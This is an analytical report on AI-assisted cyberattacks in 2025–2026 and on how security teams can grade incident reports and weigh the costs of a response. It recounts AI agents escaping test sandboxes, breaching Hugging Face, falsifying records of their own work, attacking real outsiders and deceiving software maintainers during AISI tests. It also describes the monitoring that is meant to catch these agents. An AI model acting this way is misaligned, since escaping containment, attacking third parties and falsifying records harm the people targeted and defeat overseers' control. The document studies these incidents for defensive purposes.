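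Attackers mostly get in by familiar routes. According to the NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026, as summarised in ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or a remote-access service. Because these routes are so common, a report of a break-in by one of them is relevant to nearly everyone but rarely news. A company that needed the report to start guarding that route was already behind.

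### Attackers get comparable models

Frontier companies restrict access to their strongest hacking models, but attackers may not need those models for long. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can run these models privately and try to remove their safeguards.

Attackers do use such models. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC announced on 24 November that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC attributed the rise largely to freely available attack frameworks combined with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The security firm Infrawatch has tracked 10,848 services running these frameworks on 8,105 machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Some of those services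 may be legitimate, since the frameworks began as tools for testing one's own defences. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the NCSC has also observed Russian hackers adapting and retraining open models for their own needs.

The evidence that open models catch up with the frontier within months is weaker. None of these agencies gives a measurement of the gap, and AISI says only that access to today's controlled capabilities "may diffuse over time". The NCSC stressed that the autumn's attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that their tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The attacks therefore show that AI has made hacking faster and cheaper, but not that criminals have anything like Mythos Preview. Still, it would be surprising if open models stopped improving before reaching that level.

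The lag between the best restricted models and open ones determines how much warning defenders get. Suppose the lag is six months. A company that reads about a new hacking ability in a restricted model then has about six months before attackers can download a model with a similar ability. It can finish a three-month security project in that time, but a twelve-month project would have needed to start six months before the report. A company that waits until attackers have used the ability against it gets no warning. For the slowest controls, even acting on the first report may be too late, so the company has to plan from the trend in model capabilities.

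### Banks, hospitals and software maintainers

This last argument applies to any organisation with a network, even if it uses no frontier model. Such an organisation has no weights to lose and no test agents to contain, so most reports about AI companies' sandboxes need not concern it, but reports of new hacking ability are relevant to it.

In a joint statement, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, the Bank of England and the Treasury judge that current frontier models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve, at higher speed and lower cost. They want firms to find, rank and fix more vulnerabilities, faster, including those in software from outside suppliers and open-source projects. They add that the statement is not intended to introduce new expectations.

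Banks depend on the people who maintain open-source software. If a frontier model finds thousands of flaws, maintainers may receive far more reports than they can check. Until they release a fix for a flaw, anyone with a similar model may find it too. For a maintainer, raising security in advance probably means being able to check reports and publish fixes quickly. This takes people and money, which many projects lack.

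Hospitals can't always update equipment without interrupting care, but they can protect a machine they can't patch in other ways, such as disconnecting it from the rest of the network. A delay can harm the public even when the victim eventually restores everything. In late November 2026, an AI-assisted attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions left millions of benefit claimants without many online services into a fifth day, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The government had not announced who was responsible.

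### What agencies and companies advise

Some official advice came before the attacks it concerned. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models*, published on 15 April 2026, described misuse of the new models as a possibility and set out how organisations could plan ahead. On 22 June, the Five Eyes agencies wrote of the coming change in hacking ability, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They asked leaders to cut unnecessary connections, patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten access and rehearse for incidents.

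By November the agencies were describing real attacks. CISA had responded to numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, though MeriTalk notes that it did not specify how many. An organisation that had started work on Singapore's advice in April would have had about seven months to prepare. This is only a modest point in favour of acting early, because the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses that organisations should have been repairing anyway.

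In August, companies made their own appeal in an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. The signatories believe there is "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" before AI-enabled attacks become far more widespread. They ask every organisation to raise its security standards as urgently as if it were already responding to an incident, putting this work ahead of everything except critical business operations. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reported on 27 August that more than 100 companies had signed, including Anthropic and Google. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* later counted more than 150 organisations, including Hugging Face.

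The letter is less demanding of the AI companies that signed it. Its recommendations for them are mostly about helping others, by giving defenders access to models, funding and training, and by sharing threat assessments. It also recommends that they make AI agents traceable. None of these recommendations covers protecting their own weights or sealing their own test environments, although several of the companies had disclosed break-ins by their models only weeks before the letter appeared. Those duties fall under the letter's general advice to every organisation.

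OpenAI and other signatories also sell the AI tools that the letter recommends. A critic quoted by CPO Magazine wanted to know that basics such as backups and secure remote access had been paid for before governments spent public money on adding AI to insecure infrastructure. The NCSC took a similar view in November. It expected AI-run defence to become the best answer eventually, but thought that such programmes would take time to mature and that organisations should put basic security first.

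In the latest and most urgent advice, on 1 December, NCSC deputy technology chief Peter Haigh urged organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and to take offline any old system that they cannot scan, patch or monitor. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he acknowledged none of this was new. The NCSC also considers risk assessments from 2025 or earlier probably out of date, according to TRT Haber. CISA's list includes keeping logs on a separate platform that is protected against tampering. This may help AI companies guard against their own models as well as outside intruders, since OpenAI's agents had tried to falsify the records of their own work.

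A report of a new incident or ability mainly gives an organisation a reason to do in weeks what it had planned to do over years. The organisation seldom learns what to do from the report, because the security advice is old.

### Do test networks exaggerate the danger?

Critics of early action can object that much of the evidence about models' hacking ability comes from "ranges", simulated networks with no active defenders. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first AI system to complete it. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, a newer version of the model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and had also completed a second range, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10.

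AISI describes these ranges as small, undefended networks in which the attacker already has a foothold. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be luck, although luck less easily explains completing a previously unsolved range. A company with good defences could reasonably have concluded that the spring results had little to do with its own network.

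That conclusion became harder to defend in December. AISI had built a tougher range, Zero Energy, with a US security company, and the NCSC helped review the design. The range has three separate sections, protected internal traffic and automated security software on its machines, and its designers planted no route for an attacker to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every run they completed, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. AISI had planned to use the range for several months, but its head, Henry de Zoete, said models got through the first time they were tested.

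Zero Energy still made things easier for the models than a well-run company would. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, turned off one important Windows protection for technical reasons, and used systems without the latest patches. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Most importantly, no person or AI system was responding to alarms. Median runs took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, long enough to give an alert security team a good chance to notice. Haigh warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

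He also thought that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. The objection is therefore now much weaker for an organisation without round-the-clock monitoring. Such an organisation has no security team to rely on, and Chismon's account suggests that it could not set one up quickly after an attack.

The objection is stronger for frontier AI companies, which have security teams and which outside observers place at around the third of RAND's five security levels. The July attack on Hugging Face is some evidence about defended networks. The agents got into a real company's systems, and its monitoring caught them within days. That delay would be tolerable for a company that can replace its passwords and rebuild its servers, but it could be far too long for one whose weights an intruder could copy in an afternoon. AISI plans to add active defenders to its ranges. Until it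 publishes those results, nobody can say with much confidence how much a good security team reduces a model's chances of success.

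## How far can an unconfirmed report be trusted?

The arguments for raising security early depend on the report being roughly true. Some reports are not, and a company that reacts to every alarming story will spend money and staff time on threats that don't exist. Its staff may also stop taking warnings seriously.

A security team can rarely confirm whether a report is true on the day it appears, but the team can look at who is making the claim and what others can check.

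### Five grades of evidence

The events of summer 2026 provide an example of each grade, from weakest to strongest.

| Grade | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unnamed sources | The first news story about a Meta model breaching another company |
| 2 | A company's own claim | Anthropic's account of three break-ins at organisations it did not name |
| 3 | A company's claim with technical details that others can check | OpenAI naming the software its models had exploited |
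| 4 | Confirmation by the victim | Hugging Face's account of the attack on its systems |
| 5 | Independent investigation, or someone else getting the same result | The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research staff at OpenAI's offices |

A low grade does not mean that a report is false. Meta, for example, confirmed within days that it was investigating an incident.

Reports with better evidence can still get details wrong. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that Modal Labs, a company that runs other firms' code, said on 28 July that OpenAI's agent had accessed its systems. The next day Hugging Face amended its account to say that Modal's infrastructure had not been compromised. One of Modal's customers had left an entry point unsecured. Any other Modal customer that moved its work elsewhere on the first day would have done so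 unnecessarily.

The grades also measure credibility, which is different from usefulness. Hugging Face's technical account was 23 pages long but did not name the package server the agents had used to reach the internet. OpenAI named it the next day in an update of seven bullet points, which was more useful to a company checking whether it ran the same product.

### Anthropic's report of an AI-run spying campaign

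Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (13 November 2025) announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, to attack about thirty organisations. A small number of attacks succeeded. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the work. The company had noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts and notifying those affected.

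Many security specialists complained that they could do little with Anthropic's report. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that investigators usually publish "indicators of compromise", traces such as the attackers' tools or the addresses of their computers. Other organisations can then search their own records for the same intruder. The report contained none. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont adds that existing products could detect the techniques Anthropic described.

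Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. The report was therefore grade 2 evidence for the public and grade 3 evidence for those partners. An AI company without such an agreement had a good reason to ask for one.

The evidence is also stronger for some parts of the report than for others. Anthropic could see the accounts and what Claude did in them, so it was well placed to know that somebody had used Claude against many targets. The attribution to China is harder to assess. Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, the choice of targets, and the fact that the hackers worked office hours and took weekends off, but he said he could not reveal all the evidence. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that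 such a group would use a closely watched American model when it had private ones. She suggested that the hackers wanted people to notice, which is possible but also hard to check.

The 80–90% figure is easy to misread. According to Anthropic's full report, people chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. People had also built the software that directed Claude, which Klein called the hardest part. He thought that without Claude, the campaign would have needed a team of about ten. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, pointed out that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which could have been done as well with ordinary tools.

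Anthropic made one clear mistake, which it corrected a day later. It first wrote that the AI made thousands of requests per second. The correction said that the AI made thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. A defender who set an alarm for thousands of requests per second would have missed this attack.

Some critics also questioned Anthropic's motives. The Stack quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who accused the company of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. That accusation has no bearing on whether the accounts existed. Murray shared the complaint about missing details but still considered the report a timely reminder to invest in security.

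The report was a good reason for a company that sold a similar coding agent to search its own customers' accounts for the same kind of use. It was much weaker evidence that AI could now run spying campaigns by itself.

### How much of the Mythos Preview claim did outsiders test?

Anthropic's claims for Mythos Preview in April 2026 are better supported, but only in part. The most striking claim was that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. AISI tested a different but related ability, carrying out a long attack on a simulated company network. The model succeeded in some attempts, although nobody was defending the network.

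So there is grade 5 evidence that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking, but AISI's result doesn't measure how many flaws the model found in real products. To confirm that number, the software's maintainers would have to check each flaw. They also have good reason to keep the details private until they release a fix, because attackers could use them. Even a true claim like this may therefore stay at grade 2 during the months when a warning is most useful.

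Later claims about the model drew more open disbelief. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* mentions a June 2026 Associated Press report that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems. Shoshanna Cox, a cyber analyst, mocked the idea that Mythos had hacked the National Security Agency, joking that it would have to drive to the agency's headquarters to reach systems with no outside connection.

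Her joke refutes the claim that a model broke in from outside, but not the claim as Straight Arrow quotes it, because authorised staff could have run the model inside a classified network or given it the code to examine. If a company deciding whether to isolate its most sensitive servers believed the exaggerated version, it would conclude that isolation no longer works. The narrower version is a reason to look for flaws inside the isolated network too.

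### "Tens of thousands" of incidents

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* (Axios, 26 September) that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Her sources were unnamed, so the total is grade 1. They described a very broad category that covered any action by a frontier model that an outside evaluator would consider problematic, including both failed and successful attempts to get past safeguards. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm.

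Some of the reported incidents came from tests in which the companies were deliberately trying to make their models misbehave. In one example Mills takes from Anthropic's published documents, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where the task could not be solved any other way. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempted escapes. Mills's sources told her that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so a large total is plausible even if misbehaviour is rare.

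The total is also compatible with Anthropic's much more reassuring finding of only four serious incidents in 481 million transcripts. Anthropic was looking for cases as bad as a break-in at a real organisation, while Mills's sources were apparently counting nearly everything that looked wrong. Another company can compare its own record with either figure only if it defines incidents the same way.

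The individual episodes in the article are more useful than the total because some of them are better supported. For example, OpenAI itself had disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. Another company could search its own records for a similar leak without knowing whether the true total was ten thousand or a hundred thousand.

### The Illinois water pump

In November 2011, a water pump failure at the Curran-Gardner Public Water District, near Springfield, Illinois, led to a well-known false alarm. A repairman checked the pump control system's records and found that someone had logged in from a Russian internet address five months earlier, using the name of a contractor, Jim Mimlitz. The district told a state agency, and the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center became involved.

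On 10 November the center reported a "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion". The report's author guessed that hackers had stolen Mimlitz's login through his mobile phone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Sorry Vladimir, our bad*. The center had meant the report as raw, preliminary information, but a security consultant blogged about it and gave the documents to reporters. The press then described the event as possibly the first successful cyberattack on American infrastructure.

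ICS-CERT, the federal team that handled attacks on industrial control systems, learned of the report on 16 November. It sent investigators to the site and worked with the FBI. ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), published on 23 November, said that the team and the FBI had found no evidence of an intrusion, stolen login details or malicious traffic from Russia.

Mimlitz had logged in himself while on holiday in Russia in June, after someone from the water district phoned and asked him to look at some data. He told the Associated Press (2011) that a quick phone call to him would have settled the matter.

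No customer lost water. The false alarm led to a federal site visit, a nearly four-hour interview with Mimlitz, and what the Associated Press called a minor panic. ICS-CERT also had to discuss a named victim in public, which it normally avoids. If other water districts had responded by banning remote logins, they would have lost the convenience that let Mimlitz help from abroad.

Part of the problem was that the story seemed to have several sources but had only one. Reason's *DHS Spread False Report of Hacking of Water Pump* recounts that the Department of Homeland Security publicly blamed the Illinois center, but a Senate subcommittee later found that the department's own intelligence office had passed the same false information to Congress and the intelligence agencies. The department defended its version as a success because it had generated "interest", according to the ACLU's *DHS Issued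 False 'Water Pump Hack' Report; Called It a 'Success'*. A utility could have heard the warning from the state, the federal government and the newspapers, though none of them had evidence beyond one misread login.

### The 80% ransomware figure

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues dated 10 April 2025, claimed that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of the four named authors worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and two at Safe Security, a security company.

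The 80.83% figure counts every attack by criminal groups labelled "AI-enabled", which made up 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks. A group that used a chatbot to polish a single email would have all its attacks counted as AI-driven, so even if the labels were correct, the figure would not measure how often AI played a part.

The labels were also doubtful. The paper's table of groups cites only CISA advisories for LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta, and Gooding (2025) found that none of the CISA advisories the paper cites mentions AI. Those four groups account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, or about three-quarters. The paper also presents WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered, although both date from 2017, before criminals had language models to use.

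Any security team could have spotted these problems in an afternoon by opening the cited advisories, but the figure circulated for months. On 11 September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the statistic was not theoretical and that AI had powered the attacks. Beaumont and other researchers publicly criticized the paper in late October, more than six months after the date on the paper. Techzine reports that MIT's business school then removed it from its website and promised a revised version.

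Nobody has calculated how much harm the mistake did. The most likely harm is that some companies bought protection against AI-written malware when they should have been fixing ordinary weaknesses. Beaumont, quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, said the firms that respond to real attacks kept finding the same causes, such as misused logins and devices that nobody had updated.

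### PromptLock

In late August 2025 the security firm ESET announced what it called the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Its researchers had found the program on VirusTotal, a public service where anyone can upload a suspicious file for scanning. ESET said it had not seen PromptLock used in a real attack and that the program was probably a proof of concept, but the idea that criminals had begun using AI ransomware spread faster than this qualification.

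The program was a prototype that researchers at New York University had uploaded while testing it. The university published an article about the research on 28 August, according to Piracy Monitor's *Anthropic AI attacked by autonomous AI platform*. ESET updated its account in early September after hearing from the researchers. The harm was probably small, mostly lost time for analysts and a round of worrying headlines.

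PromptLock was a false alarm in that researchers, not criminals, had written it, but the program was real. It used a publicly available OpenAI model to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, so defenders had some reason to expect criminals to try the same thing. A company that dismissed the whole story after learning who wrote the program would have missed that warning.

These three cases can't show how often reports are false, because people remember them for being false. But each began with something real (a login from Russia, a list of ransomware attacks, a working program) that someone then explained wrongly. The confirmed incidents of 2026 had a milder version of the same problem. OpenAI was wrong at first about why its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic later withdrew part of its explanation of its own incidents. It therefore makes sense to act sooner on what somebody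 observed than on their explanation of it.

The false alarms of 2025 are also poor evidence about later reports. By November 2026, British and American agencies were describing AI-assisted attacks they had seen themselves.

### Was OpenAI's announcement a publicity stunt?

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow that OpenAI's July statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, noticed that both companies came out of it well. OpenAI could show off a frighteningly capable model while appearing responsible, and Hugging Face could present itself as a champion of open collaboration.

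Hutchins accused OpenAI of recklessness, not of inventing the break-in, though AI companies do have a motive to make their models sound powerful. In his view, the company had weakened its models' safeguards, run the models in poor sandboxes and watched them too loosely to stop them in time. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a German media lab, similarly objected that talk of a model "going rogue" shifts the blame away from the people who ran the experiment.

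The critics' version is more useful to other companies than the dramatic one. A security team can check its own tests for the three weaknesses that Hutchins listed, but it can do little about a mysterious rogue intelligence.

There is strong evidence that the break-in happened. According to The National (2026), Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, before it knew that OpenAI was involved, and said it had reported the incident to law enforcement. JFrog, which makes the package server, confirmed it had fixed the flaw the agents exploited. The METR and Redwood Research staff later read the agents' records. A stunt would have required all these organisations to cooperate, and Hugging Face to start before OpenAI contacted it.

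People raised similar suspicions about Anthropic. In Straight Arrow's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*, the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz asked why the company was only now sharing an incident from three months earlier. Anthropic said it hadn't known about the incident until OpenAI's disclosure led it to look. Jake Moore, of ESET, thought the publicity OpenAI had enjoyed made it easier for Anthropic to admit its own failures. If he is right, rivals benefited from a warning that Anthropic might otherwise have kept to itself.

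A company's interests can also lead it to play an incident down. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI's 28 July update presented the attack as an isolated event. As quoted by Forlini, OpenAI made the narrower claim that it had found no other activity as severe or as large, and it acknowledged that its models had broken into four accounts on other services. OpenAI disclosed a separate incident a week later, and more followed in September, so a reader who relied on Malwarebytes' summary would have stopped looking too soon.

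In general, a company's admission that its own models broke the law or harmed someone deserves more trust than its claim to have caught a sophisticated enemy. The admission exposes the company to lawsuits and official inquiries, while the claim carries little risk and may help it sell security products. Neither deserves much trust about how widespread a problem is, since the company may not have finished investigating.

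### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

AISI had its own incident a week after OpenAI's announcement. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two simulated networks, in which seven models made 122 attempts at a hacking task. In 10 of those attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

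In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within about an hour of the alert. It found no resulting real-world harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
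| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

These numbers work out to a rate of 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but they are not reliable estimates. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, deliberately allowed internet access and given the agents no rule against using it against outsiders. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the limits of the task. This mistake can't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct.

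AISI's findings support the general claim that capable models, when given a hard hacking task, will sometimes attack real targets that nobody asked them to attack. They don't replicate the Hugging Face incident, because no agent broke out of AISI's sandbox. AISI found this behavior in models from two companies, in tests that neither company ran. It has no model to sell, and it had to admit embarrassing mistakes of its own. As a government body, it also had to report what had happened to GitHub and to the GitHub users its agents had dealt with. This is hard to reconcile with the idea, which Out-Law notes some commentators raised, that the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools.

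AISI's explanation has not yet had outside review. AISI planned to have METR examine the incident and could not yet say whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people.

### Three questions for the first day

Within a day, a security team can usually find out who confirms the report, which of its claims anyone can check, and whether its own company runs a similar setup, though it can't settle every question that quickly.

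To find out who confirms a report, the team should trace each version back to whoever saw something first-hand. Ten news articles based on one statement count as one source. Confirmation from a victim is much stronger evidence, and a phone call is sometimes the quickest way to get it, as it could have been for the Illinois investigators.

The team may be able to check a technical indicator, a cited document or the company's own logs. If the report contains no indicators, it can ask for them privately. The team can also search its own records for the reported outcome, as Anthropic did in July.

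The setup includes how a company tests its models, as well as its software. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) quotes experts who blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and notes that both companies had relaxed their models' safeguards for the tests. Any company that tests models this way is similar in a relevant respect, even if it has never used the same package server or outside tester.

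| Report | Who confirmed it at the time? | What could another AI company check? | Did it run a similar setup? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face break-in, 21 July 2026 | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Its own test records, for contact with the internet | Yes, if it ran hacking tests with safeguards relaxed |
| GTG-1002, November 2025 | Only Anthropic | Customer accounts, and indicators if Anthropic shared them | Yes, if it sold a coding agent |
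| "Tens of thousands" of incidents, September 2026 | Unnamed people, though OpenAI had confirmed some episodes | Its own records, for the confirmed kinds of episode | Probably |
| 80% of ransomware is AI-driven, 2025 | Only the authors | The advisories that the paper cited | Irrelevant until the figure held up |

AISI's own incident shows how useful the third question can be. Its agents took unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July, after OpenAI's announcement and after Anthropic had stopped all its hacking tests. AISI was still giving capable models open internet access, with their filters off and without monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. It later wrote that it had once judged this risk acceptable and had not revisited the judgement quickly enough as models improved. After OpenAI's announcement, AISI could have recognised that its own agents didn't need to exploit a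 flaw to reach the internet, even without knowing which flaw OpenAI's agents had exploited.

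## What does extra security cost, and does it work?

Even when a report is true, a company can spend too much on its response or buy the wrong defence. The measures OpenAI and Anthropic took after July 2026 give a rough idea of the cost. Both companies were by then dealing with their own incidents, so few of these measures were pre-emptive, but a competitor that copied them would face many of the same costs.

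### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that immediately after the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that involved running code or using tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided job by job what else could restart. Four weeks after the incident became public, many jobs involving its next model, Astra, were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

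OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this type of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to a later OpenAI post, *Path to Astra*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and product work continued.

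OpenAI paused a second time on 20 September, when a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. It stopped training its frontier models and using them internally. It resumed both on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The two pauses took up about 25 of the 72 days between OpenAI's announcement of the break-in and 1 October, or roughly a third. The pauses covered somewhat different work, and other research continued throughout, so this share is a crude measure of what the company lost.

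OpenAI also dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. By 3 December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* cited "recent" safety reports on GPT-6.2, so the company seems to have lost a couple of months rather than a whole line of models.

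The break-in was not the only reason for OpenAI's August measures. OpenAI also cited early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level of hacking ability in the company's own policy. It would have needed stronger protection for such a model even if nobody had attacked Hugging Face. A less flattering guess, from the blog thezvi, is that heavier use of reinforcement learning was making OpenAI's models misbehave too visibly for the company to ignore. If that is right, the pauses were partly for repairing a faulty training process, and a competitor with a sounder process might not need to do as much.

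### Computing and staff

Experts told Fortune in early August that OpenAI had probably used between $4 million and $15 million worth of computing to investigate the hack. That estimate excludes staff time, the pauses and the new defences. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring, which checks what models do during training, testing and internal use, needs roughly 20% as much computing as the model activity it covers, though the figure varies a lot from job to job. The effect on the company's total computing depends on how much activity is monitored. If monitored activity made up 30% of the total, monitoring would add 6% (0.3 × 0.2). But a team with a fixed amount of computing can do only about 83% as much monitored work as before, because every 100 units of model activity now need 120 units of computing.

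The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the overhead, so the company and its research will bear it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to monitoring as well as to alignment research.

Anthropic's extra security measures mostly interrupted work and took up staff time. In an August post on its alignment and security efforts, Anthropic reported that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It also reassigned about 150 engineers. If all of them worked full-time on security, other projects would lose 12.5 engineer-years of work each month. Earlier in August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic had said that it did not need to slow down. Both statements can be true, because a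 company can pause its riskiest environments while most of its training continues.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier models' use of code and internet tools in research clusters | Restarted job by job from late July |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models due for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
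| OpenAI | Training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |

Most of these losses came from stopping work at short notice. A company that hardens its systems before an incident can build the new environment first and move each job when it is ready, and it has no break-in to investigate. It would probably lose less than OpenAI did in getting the same protection, although the 20% overhead would be just as high.

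### Costs that no budget shows

Some of the delayed work was safety work. OpenAI chose to move safety and alignment jobs to the new systems first, which suggests that the shutdown had interrupted them too. Anthropic's halted evaluations were meant to measure how dangerous its models were. A company that stops such tests for a month lowers its risk of accidents during testing but knows less about the models it is building. So it makes sense to repair the test environments before other research systems.

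Alarm fatigue is harder to see. When most alarms are false, the people who answer them start to assume the next one will be false too. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 runs a day, and 10 of them contain real violations. If it catches all 10 but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless runs, staff will receive about 1,010 alerts a day, and only about 1% of them will be real. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take around 500 hours of staff time every day. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless run in 10,000.

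OpenAI accepts many false alarms in its first automatic check so that it misses fewer real problems. More thorough automated reviewers then discard most of the false alarms before a person sees them, so some of the extra computing reduces the amount people have to review.

Strict controls also interrupt ordinary work. IT Brief UK reports that when OpenAI brought an earlier internal model back into limited use after it had misbehaved, the company deliberately made the first controls conservative and later adjusted them to reduce unnecessary disruption. Starting with strict controls is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, as long as someone later loosens them.

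Companies also risk preparing only for the last incident. In July, OpenAI's agents got out through a shared package server, and the company responded partly by removing shared services that might be vulnerable. Mint reports that Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, warned reporters in August that the new measures were "by no means sufficient" because models were improving so fast. In September, a model got out through a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that matches website names to addresses.

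People at OpenAI disagreed about how much the July attack should guide them. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*, some staff saw it as a one-off, while other executives and researchers had limited confidence that they could prevent all problematic behaviour. The September escape makes it harder to see models getting out of their sandboxes as a one-off. It is weaker evidence about hundreds of agents attacking another company together, which did not happen again that month.

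Some security measures also take useful tools away from defenders. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* notes that the models OpenAI and Anthropic sell have safeguards limiting their advanced hacking abilities, although some customers get versions without them. A defender analysing an attack may need the abilities those safeguards block. Hugging Face's July notice, quoted in The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info*, advised organisations to have a capable model ready on their own systems before an incident, partly "to avoid guardrail lockout". If every AI company tightened its filters after each report of misuse, more defenders would run into this problem. Sealing a test environment or protecting model weights does not have this drawback.

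### OpenAI replays the July attack

Against these costs, OpenAI can point to a striking test result. It took the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack and ran its new monitoring on it. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. (On OpenAI's earlier timeline, agents had reached the internet about three days before the attack. Either "more than 30 hours" is a cautious figure or the test counts from a later escape.)

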